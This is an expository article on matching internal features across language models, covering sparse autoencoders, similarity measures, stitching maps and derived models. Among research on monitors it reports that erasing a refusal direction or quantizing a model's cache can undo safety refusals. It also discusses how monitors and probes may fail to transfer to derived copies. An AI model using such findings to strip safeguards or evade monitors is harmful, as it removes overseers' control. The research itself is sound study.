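# Matching features across AI models: universality, distillation, quantization and model identity

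## What features are, and how distilled and quantized models derive from a source

Feature matching is the search for the parts of two neural networks that represent the same thing. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The numbers that govern these operations, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by hand, so two networks can do the same job with very different weights. For more than a decade, researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inside of neural networks, have asked how much such networks have in common internally. For example, if one network contains something that responds to French text, they want to know whether the other does too, and how to find it.

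The question matters in practice because developers fine-tune models for new tasks, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and train smaller models to imitate them. A safety team may have spent months studying the original model while users run a model derived from it.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Image models compute one for each small patch of a picture. The length of the list varies between models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares models including Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 numbers per token, and Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension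 for each number.

A feature is a direction in this space that is active, meaning that the arrow extends some way along it, when a particular concept or pattern is present in the input. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks store concepts this way. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized the phrase. If the assumption holds, one can measure a concept by projecting the activation onto its direction. One can also change the concept by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to a model's activations while it runs and observing the effect on the output.

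Refusal is a well-known example of a feature that corresponds to a single direction. Arditi and colleagues found this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding it made models refuse, and erasing it made them comply. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the effect of adding the direction depends on its length, whereas erasing it removes everything along the same line, regardless of its length. A copy of the model could presumably keep that line but need a different amount added to get the same effect.

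It is unsettled how widely the hypothesis holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version, on which every feature is a direction, almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Yao and colleagues mention days and months as an exception, because models arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

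### Superposition

Some neurons respond to only one feature, such as "French", but in large language models these seem to be rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has far more that are nearly perpendicular, and features that use these interfere only slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in small networks with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were often active, the networks represented only the two most important. When the features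 were rare enough, the networks represented all five, because two features interfere only when both are active. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for getting the directions back out. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one place in a finished model. It learns a dictionary, a list of feature directions from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few at a time. The version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to small language models fits in three lines:

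c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here x is the activation and x̂ the reconstruction. Each row of the matrix M is one feature direction f, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code c records how active each feature is. The loss increases with the reconstruction error and the size of the code, and α sets their relative weight. Every f keeps length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower its loss without using fewer features, by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to compensate.

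Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features: f₁ = (1, 0) for city names, f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for dates and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for computer code. Let b be zero and α be 0.1. A city name of strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). Multiplying by M gives 2, −1 and −1, ReLU sets the negatives to zero, and the resulting code (2, 0, 0) rebuilds (2, 0) exactly, with a loss of 0.2. If a token carries both a city name and a date, each at strength 2, the activation is their sum, (1, 1.73). The code is then (1, 1, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), half the activation, with a loss of 1.2. This error comes from interference between the two features, which does little harm as long as they rarely occur together. The first entry of the activation is also a polysemantic neuron, because it is −1 both for a date of strength 2 and for computer code of strength 2.

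Real dictionaries are much bigger. Lan and colleagues use dictionaries of 16,384 features for the Gemma models. Many SAEs also learn two vectors per feature, an encoder vector that detects the feature and a decoder vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Cunningham's version used one vector for both. Some SAEs keep only the K largest entries of the code instead of using the penalty. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision models.

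Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. Subtracting it from the activations mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, so the model was apparently using that direction to finish words like "let's". But a dictionary is an estimate, and Barez and colleagues warn that training is sensitive to the starting point and the settings, and that features can duplicate or absorb one another.

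### Why two models do not line up number by number

Comparing two models by matching entries with the same number, such as entry 17 in each, fails even when the models compute exactly the same function. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) note in *Convergent Learning* that one can shuffle the neurons within a layer, shuffle their outgoing weights to match, and get an equivalent network. The numbering of features in a dictionary is just as arbitrary.

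Transformers allow something more drastic. Their layers pass information along in a shared running activation, the residual stream, and one can rotate the axes of that whole space without changing any output. If X holds the activations, W a weight matrix that reads them and R a rotation, then

XWᵀ = (XR)(RᵀWᵀ)

because R and Rᵀ cancel. The normalization step between blocks, in the form that many models use, depends only on the length of the activation, which a rotation preserves. *ConQuR* (2026) adds the condition that every block must share the same rotation. Inside a layer's hidden neurons the trick does not work, since a function like ReLU acts on each entry separately and so gives the individual axes a meaning. This is more than a curiosity for copies of a model. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to get rid of extreme values before storing a model in 4 bits, so a compressed copy may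 not even have its source's coordinates.

No rotation can align models of different widths, because 2,304 axes cannot map one to one onto 3,584. Models are also harder to compare when their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ. If one tokenizer keeps "unhappiness" as a single token and another splits it into three, no activation in the second model clearly corresponds to the one in the first. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only models with the same tokenizer.

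Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim about "the same representation" is incomplete unless it specifies which transformations count as mere changes of description. Their analysis also explains the appeal of dictionaries. Rotating the activations and the dictionary together leaves the code unchanged, and sparsity rules out most ways of mixing the features, which leaves their order and sign undetermined. The remaining task is to match the features, and the natural evidence for a match is that both features are active on the same inputs.

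Researchers tried matching neurons across networks long before they had SAEs. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and paired each neuron with its best-correlated partner in another network. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, which suggests that the networks learned some neurons in common and others that were unique to one network. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight vision models with different architectures and training, kept only pairs in which each neuron was among the other's closest matches, and typically found around 50 shared concepts. The yield was lower in language models, where *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) counted only 1–5% of neurons as universal across five training runs. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit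 Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues studied models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that ten times as many neurons bring only about three to five times as many matches. They reason that a neuron dominated by one feature will recur in other networks, while a neuron that mixes many features does so in a way specific to its network.

### Three claims about universality

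"Universality" covers at least three different claims about what models have in common.

The simplest way two models can be alike is to have the same features. If one model has a feature that is active on certain apostrophes, the other has a feature that is active on the same ones. This doesn't determine the direction of either feature in activation space.

Lan and colleagues propose one claim about how features are arranged relative to each other, which they call analogous feature universality. It holds that even where dictionaries differ in their individual features, the spaces those features span are similar up to rotation. They cite the months, whose features form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. If this holds widely, a suitable map between the spaces could transfer a steering direction from one model to another.

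The claim about local neighbourhoods concerns inputs, not features. Two models agree in this sense if both place the same few photographs closest to a given photograph of a spaniel, even if the distances differ. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that models converge on this much and perhaps no more. They challenge a stronger proposal by Huh and colleagues (2024), that models approach one shared representation of reality as they become more capable. The question is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement on larger-scale structure too, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the statistical correction used by Gröger's team can itself remove a global trend.

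Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. For example, a list of nearest neighbours does not identify any direction that one could monitor or steer.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and quantization

Any similarity between two models from unrelated training runs needs explaining. A derived model is made from another model, so some similarity is expected, and how much depends on what the procedure carries over from the source.

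Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new data to change its outputs. It starts from the source's weights and normally keeps the architecture and tokenizer.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe several forms. In the classical one the student matches the teacher's probabilities. After each stretch of text the teacher assigns a probability q(a) to every possible next token a, the student assigns π(a), and training minimizes

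−Σ q(a) log π(a)

which is smallest when the two agree everywhere. This teaches the student about the runners-up as well as the winner, but it requires access to the probabilities and, in its standard form, a shared vocabulary. A cruder method trains the student on answers that the teacher has written, for which the text alone is enough. The drawback is that the student only ever practises on the teacher's sentences. If it makes a wrong step in the middle of a proof, it is somewhere the teacher's answer never went. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the answer and having the teacher score it token by token.

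The training signal can be as limited as the teacher's ranking of candidate tokens, which is all that *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (2026) passes on. Song and Zheng cite evidence that a student may learn a teacher's style of answering without its competence. None of these objectives uses the teacher's activations, so any similarity between the teacher's and student's features must arise indirectly.

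Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The basic method, which *SEPTQ* (2026) takes as its starting point, rounds each weight to the nearest value on a grid. The number of bits determines how many values the grid has (16 for 4 bits), a scale S sets the spacing between them, and a zero point shifts the grid to where the weights lie. With S = 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. *SEPTQ* and similar methods choose the stored weights to keep each layer's output on sample data, not just each weight, close to the original. Some schemes also round the activations.

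| Procedure | Weights | Architecture | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Begin as the source's, then drift | Normally kept | Changed on purpose |
| Distillation | Usually the student's own | Free to differ | Imitated |
| Quantization | Rounded, sometimes after a rotation | Kept | Approximated |

Pruning, which deletes weights, and merging, which combines the weights of several models, produce derived models too.

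### Three senses of "the same model"

Suppose a laboratory reports that a model refuses to help with weapons, a licence restricts its use, or a developer guarantees that it will accept being shut down. Someone then runs a 4-bit copy of the model, or a student model trained on its answers. Whether the report, licence or guarantee covers the new model depends on what counts as the same model.

One meaning of model identity is lineage, which is the history of the weights or outputs a model was made from. Lineage determines which models fall under a licence that extends to everything made from a named model. Whether a distilled student is covered depends on whether the licence extends to models made from outputs as well as weights. Rotating or renumbering the weights does not change a model's lineage but may hide it, which is why tests of lineage exist.

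Sameness can also mean similar behaviour, which is a matter of degree and depends on the measure. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model with a copy stored at 5.70 bits per weight and found that their most likely next token differed at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. Larger changes may not show up in benchmark scores. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) observes that two models with identical accuracy may get different questions right, and *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that quantization can destroy a model's safety training while barely changing its accuracy.

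A model can behave differently even when its weights are unchanged. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studied the effect of rounding only the cache, which stores intermediate results while the model writes. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B switched from refusing to complying on 465 harmful prompts, and each new answer differed from the original starting with the first token. Mistral-7B made the same switch on 50 prompts. By lineage these are still the same models, but a report that they refuse such requests is no longer accurate.

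The remaining meaning is sameness of internal features. Feature fidelity is the degree to which the derived model's features are active on the same inputs as the source's. This matters when the original finding was about the model's internals, such as when a monitor raises an alarm whenever a certain direction becomes active. A rotated copy gives identical answers and has the same features, but the monitor would read the wrong direction until someone rotated the monitor too. A student might give the right answers without having any counterpart to that direction.

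A shutdown guarantee could fall under either of the last two meanings, so knowing that a copy derives from the source doesn't establish that the guarantee still holds. If the guarantee is based on behavioral tests, the copy needs to behave the same way in the situations that matter, including rare ones the tests may have missed. If it is based on a mechanism found inside the model, the copy needs to have that mechanism.

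## Comparing whole representation spaces across models

The coarsest way to compare the insides of two models is to use all their activations at once, without looking for features first. Researchers run the same n inputs, such as sentences or photographs, through both models and collect the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. The same row in each table comes from the same input, but the columns don't correspond and may differ in number, so a similarity measure can rely only on the correspondence between rows.

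### Four measures of similarity

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each model, a and b, such that the projections onto them rise and fall together across the inputs as closely as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb)

CCA then finds the next-best pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. Reversibly rotating, stretching or mixing the axes of either model doesn't change the score. However, CCA counts a direction along which the activations barely vary as much as any other, even if it is mostly noise. A common variant, SVCCA, discards the low-variance directions first.

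Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, takes the distance between every two inputs in each model and correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA = corr(d_X(i, j), d_Y(i, j))

With ordinary distances, rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves the score alone. Stretching a single axis changes it.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has the same blind spots but uses inner products instead of distances. One subtracts the average activation from every row and computes K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. An entry of K is large and positive when two inputs lie far from the average in the same direction. Then

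CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Mutual nearest neighbours is the least demanding of the four. For each input i, one lists its k closest inputs in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the overlap:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The distances can change in any way that leaves the lists intact.

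A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose a model has one number per activation and places a spaniel at 0, a terrier at 1, a cat at 3 and a lorry at 20. A second model swaps the terrier and the cat, giving 0, 3, 1 and 20. The average is 6 in both, and subtracting it gives (−6, −5, −3, 14) and (−6, −3, −5, 14). With one number per activation, ⟨K, L⟩ is the square of the summed products, (36 + 15 + 15 + 196)² = 262², and ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are both 36 + 25 + 9 + 196 = 266. So CKA is 262²/266², or 0.97. The score is this high mainly because the lorry is far from everything else and contributes 196 to each sum. Yet no input has the same nearest neighbour in both models. For example, the spaniel's is the terrier in the first and the cat in the second.

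A third model keeps the first one's order but has the lorry moved inward to 6. Every item has the same nearest neighbour as in the first model, but CKA between the two models drops to 0.88. The first model is therefore closer to the second when measured by CKA, but closer to the third when measured by nearest neighbours.

All four measures can also take dictionary features as input instead of raw activations, as Lan and colleagues do with SVCCA and RSA.

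### Stitching maps

A stitching map provides a way to transfer findings from one model to another, which a similarity score does not. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed an early version in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) developed it into a test. The test joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, the stitching map. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the late layers.

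*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) did this for pairs of language models from the same family, using two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2.

1. Fix a layer in the smaller model, and choose the layer of the larger one that has the highest SVCCA score with it.
2. Run 180,000 samples of web text through both models and store the two activations for every token. This requires a shared tokenizer.
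3. Fit two affine maps (a matrix plus an offset), U from the small model up to the large one and D back down.
4. On another 1,000 samples, feed the mapped activations into the receiving model's remaining layers and measure how well it predicts the next token.

If s and t are the small and large models' activations for the same token, the fitting step minimizes

‖U(s) − t‖² + ‖D(t) − s‖² + ‖D(U(s)) − s‖² + ‖U(D(t)) − t‖²

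The last two terms push the maps to undo each other.

GPT-2 small alone has a prediction loss of 3.07, and GPT-2 medium alone has 2.77 (lower is better). The first half of small stitched to the second half of medium has a loss of 3.08. This is about as good as one could hope for, since the later layers cannot use information that the earlier ones did not compute. The Gemma pair did worse. Activations from the 2B model gave a loss of 3.28 in the 9B model, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone.

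Chen and colleagues fitted the maps to reproduce activations. Many earlier stitching experiments instead trained the connecting layer on the final task, which makes a good result harder to interpret. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy even when the stitch fed a late layer's output into a much earlier layer of the other network. They suspect that such a stitch finds some other input that produces the right answers, rather than recovering the activations that the receiving layer normally gets. The accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In one experiment on photographs of faces in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), always guessing the more common label was 80.5% accurate, which is 88% of the receiving network's accuracy.

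### Carrying dictionaries, detectors and steering directions across

Affine maps can transfer a whole sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a small model to a large one. One map takes the large model's activation into the small model's space, the small model's SAE reconstructs it there, and a second map takes the reconstruction back. Because both maps are affine, they merge with the SAE's matrices, and the result is an ordinary SAE for the large model with transformed encoder and decoder vectors.

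These transplanted dictionaries work, but not well. For Gemma, the share of variance the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 21% in the 2B model to 42% in the 9B model. For GPT-2 it rose from 11% to 39%, and for Pythia from 17% to 52%. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the transplanted features can span only as many dimensions as the small model has. The dictionaries were more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia, Chen and colleagues reached high reconstruction quality with 30–50% less computation than starting from random values.

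Single directions gave mixed results. The team trained linear detectors (probes) on Pythia-70m and moved them to Pythia-160m, where they beat random features on most of eight classification datasets, but not on those about programming languages and natural languages. For steering, the team computed a direction for each of 20 European languages by subtracting average activations on English from average activations on that language. They then measured how often Gemma-2-9B answered 163 English prompts in the target language.

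| Language | Steered with the 9B model's own direction | Steered with the direction from the 2B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Directions for languages that are common in web text carried over better, perhaps because the map fits best where it had the most training data. The French row shows that the large model's own direction is not always a good standard for comparison. Averaging over languages would hide most of this variation. Steering towards answer formats in chat-tuned models was even weaker. Chen and colleagues suspect that their maps incorrectly transfer the information encoded in the special tokens that mark chat turns, because the maps were not trained on those tokens.

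To find out which kinds of feature carry over, they had another model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the content. A feature active on the last comma of a list stays active after such a rewrite, but a feature for food does not. They then compared each feature's contribution to next-token predictions before and after the move. In GPT-2, structural features mostly carried over, while content features either carried over very well or hardly at all. This is less reassuring for someone who wants to monitor a fairly specific kind of content, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the feature they rely on might be one that hardly carries over.

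A detector and a steering direction also need different treatment. A steering direction goes through the forward map, because it is something one adds to the target model. A detector w has to read the target model's activation h, so one maps h back to the source model with the reverse matrix M and applies w there:

w · (Mh) = (Mᵀw) · h

The transplanted detector is therefore Mᵀw; the offset only shifts every score by the same amount. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then applied both rules to three models from different companies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). Detectors for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the above-chance accuracy of the target model's own detector. Steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect and did worse than the detectors in 11 of 12 comparisons.

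Detectors can therefore transfer between models with no common weights, but a map can preserve the one direction a detector uses while losing much else. The maps predicted 48–70% of the variance of the target's activations on neutral text and only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. *VERS* (2026) reports the same pattern within the Qwen3 family. A direction from the 1.7B model made the reasoning of models of up to 235B parameters shorter and less hesitant. However, a tool built for the 1.7B model to describe activations in words and reconstruct them from the description recovered 63% of the variance for that model but only 33–39% for larger ones.

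How well a map works also depends on the data used to fit it. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) fitted linear maps between 20 pairs of models on questions about common misconceptions. At three-quarters of the models' depth, these maps explained 34% of the variance on held-out questions, while maps fitted to shuffled pairs did worse than always predicting the average activation. On arithmetic problems, the real maps' errors were several times larger than those from predicting the average. The paper concludes that the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate subspaces. It seems at least as likely to me that the maps had too little training data. About 570 questions are too few to determine a matrix with up to 8,192 inputs, so there is little reason to expect it to work on anything else.

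Researchers can also compare models without fitting a map between their representation spaces. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference examples. Rotating or rescaling the space does not change these angles, so they are comparable across models given the same reference examples.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

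Successes like these are relevant to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that capable models approach one shared representation of reality, even when they differ in training data, objectives and kinds of input. Their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, and the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped more when the language model was better.

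Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that much of the apparent convergence, particularly in CKA, is an artefact of model size. Width inflates CKA because even two tables of unrelated random numbers score above zero, by an amount that grows roughly with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. That ratio reached 8 in the Wikipedia comparison. Width hardly affects neighbour overlap, whose chance level is k/(n − 1), about 1% here. Depth inflates the reported score because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

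Their remedy is to calibrate the score against shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each caption goes with a random image. Use the same shuffle for all of its layers, and compute the maximum again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Pool T with the shuffled maxima and take the value that cuts off the top 5%. Call it c.
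5. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c.

If T is 0.7 and c is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.5. A perfect match still scores 1.

The team applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Linear CKA's correlation with the language models' performance ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They drew the more modest conclusion that only the neighbourhoods converge, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

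### The reply, and a third position

The objection of Shi and colleagues, that this calibration can itself remove a trend, rests on how CKA behaves by chance. For shuffled inputs, they calculate the average CKA of two layers as

√(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1)

where P is the effective number of dimensions over which a layer's activations spread. This varies a great deal between layers. After shuffling, the maximum tends to come from the most spread-out layers, which need not be the ones that match best when the inputs are in order. Suppose a small model scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2, and a large one scores 0.6, but one of its layers is so spread out that the threshold is 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27. The trend has reversed, although the large model's best match is better.

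They found this in real model families. The figures below are rank correlations between language-model size and the highest CKA score across all layers, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend, contrary to the team's advance prediction, because its raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When the team compared only the middle layers, or only the last layers, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. These results are good evidence that the choice of protocol matters, but they do not establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Normalizing the activations differently changed the BLOOMZ trend at middle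 depth from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, so that trend is weak evidence for or against convergence.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* takes a third position. It objects that the Aristotelian comparison changes two things at once, since neighbour overlap is local and disregards distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a measure that is global and disregards distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the shortest total length, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and tended to grow with model size, much like neighbour overlap.

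The paper then made both measures stricter by giving less weight to shared links whose lengths differ between the models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, so the more telling result is that the advantage of larger models also shrank on both measures. The paper concludes that models converge on which things are related, at both short and long range, but much less on how far apart they are.

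Shi and colleagues doubt the "far" part. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the spaniel and lorry example, the tree contains only these links. In their measurements, they made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score.

The lattice representation hypothesis offers a framework for the whole dispute by arranging the possible tests of agreement by strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every neighbour list, but passing a weaker test doesn't guarantee passing a stronger one. The hypothesis defines what two models share as the set of tests they pass, and studies that seem to contradict each other have often applied different tests. This seems right, and it means that a claim of similarity also has to specify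 the measure, the layers and the inputs.

The overlap score also depends on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. With more images, the ten nearest neighbours are much closer, so the test is finer. Relative to chance, the overlap rose from 2.3 times the chance level to about 14 times.

### What a high score says about two particular models

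Calibration against shuffled data tests whether two models have anything in common. Capable models nearly always pass. All 204 vision–language pairs did, though in no pair was one model made from the other. Using CKA as a fingerprint to show that two models are related by lineage therefore requires scores clearly above those of unrelated models of similar ability, on the same inputs and layers.

The fit between related models may be only slightly better than the fit between other pairs. Of the 20 pairs that Armstrong and colleagues tested, the best-fitting map explained 68% of the variance. It ran from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.2-1B, which its developer trained partly by distillation from larger Llama models. The maps for the other 19 pairs explained at least 62%. Close agreement on a finer test does not show that one model derives from another either. When Shi and colleagues enlarged the set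 of images, neighbour overlap barely changed for Pythia models that had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, even though none of them derives from another.

A high score is even less informative about a particular feature. Suppose a model's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and a second model is identical except that it lacks the second direction. CKA between them is 100/√(100² + 1²), or 0.99995, but a safety monitor that reads the missing direction would have no signal to detect in the second model.

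## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

Researchers have to compare features individually to learn whether a second model has a particular feature. They usually train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and then match features between the two dictionaries, but they can also train a single dictionary on both models.

### Pairing features by when they are active

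The matching procedure has five steps.

1. Train or download an SAE for one layer of each model.
2. Run the same text through both models and record how active every feature is on every token.
3. Correlate each feature of model A with each feature of model B across the tokens.
4. Pair features that correlate highly.
5. Score the pairs, for example by their average correlation.

If aᵢ(t) and bⱼ(t) are the activities of feature i in A and feature j in B on token t, step 3 computes

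r(i, j) = corr(aᵢ(t), bⱼ(t))

Comparing features by their activity on the same text uses only when and how strongly each feature activates, so the models can have different widths. If both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, one can skip the text and compute the cosine similarity between decoder vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

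Step 2 requires tokens that correspond across models, but different tokenizers can split the same text differently. For example, one may have "1989" as a single token while another has "198" and "9". *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) handles this by adapting a method that Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used for two models. It extends a window of tokens in each model until all the windows contain the same text, then uses the activation at the last token of each window. Across four models from different developers, 93% of the windows were a single token in every model.

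There are two common rules for step 4, and they can give different answers. Suppose each model has three features, with these correlations:

| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A₂ | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Nearest-partner pairing matches each feature of A with its best partner in B. It pairs both A₁ and A₂ with B₁, and A₃ with B₃, for an average correlation of 0.82, and leaves B₂ unmatched. Starting from B instead pairs both B₁ and B₂ with A₁ and leaves only A₂ unmatched.

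One-to-one pairing uses every feature exactly once and maximizes the total correlation. The best pairing here is A₁ with B₂, A₂ with B₁ and A₃ with B₃, for a total of 2.35 and an average of 0.78. It leaves out the strongest pair in the table, A₁ with B₁, because A₁ also correlates well with B₂, while A₂ correlates well only with B₁. Keeping the strongest pair would leave A₂ with a correlation of 0.3 and lower the total to 1.9. Three features have only six possible pairings, so it is easy to check them all. For real dictionaries, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying every one.

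The better rule depends on the purpose. Someone looking for B's closest counterpart to A₁ should choose B₁, even if other features also match it, but a count of the features the dictionaries share should include B₁ only once. One-to-one pairing also assigns partners to features that have no real counterpart, so it needs a threshold below which a pair doesn't count.

### Feature pairs across language models

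Lan and colleagues applied this procedure to several pairs of language models, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. They used 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text per comparison and nearest-partner pairing. They then discarded a pair if

- one of the features had punctuation, a space, a line break or a special token among its five strongest activations,
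- the two features had no keyword in common among those five,
- several features had the same partner, or
- the correlation was below 0.1.

Punctuation is dropped because models often use such tokens to store information about the preceding text. A feature active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may be about names, and one active on the mark in "that cat ate!" may be about food. If correlation is computed on little text, it could pair the two features.

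These filters remove most of the dictionary. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, filtering out punctuation and similar tokens left 8,170 of 32,768 features, and then removing shared partners left 4,796 (15%). In most comparisons about 20% of features remained, with a range of 10–30%, but for the Llama pair it was 7%.

The team then tested whether the surviving features are arranged similarly in the two models. They put the decoder vectors of each pair in matching rows of two tables and applied SVCCA and RSA, which other researchers apply to activations. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings of the same features. Middle layers matched best. In the Pythia comparison, the highest scores were between layers 1–3 of the smaller model and layers 4–7 of the larger, while layer 0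 scored no better than chance against any layer. The Llama pair, compared at layer 25 of 32, had an SVCCA of only 0.3.

Random pairing is a weak baseline because any real correspondence will beat it. A stricter control tests whether SAEs find similar features in any network that reads the same text. The team trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights (apart from the embedding layer) and compared them with SAEs for the trained model. The similarity scores were very low, and only 1% of pairs survived the filters. This is some evidence that the matches reflect what the models learned. However, the team trained the SAEs for this control on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs. With SAEs trained this briefly, only 2–4% of pairs survived even when both models had trained weights.

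They also scored groups of features about one topic. These are the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m:

| Topic | Feature pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
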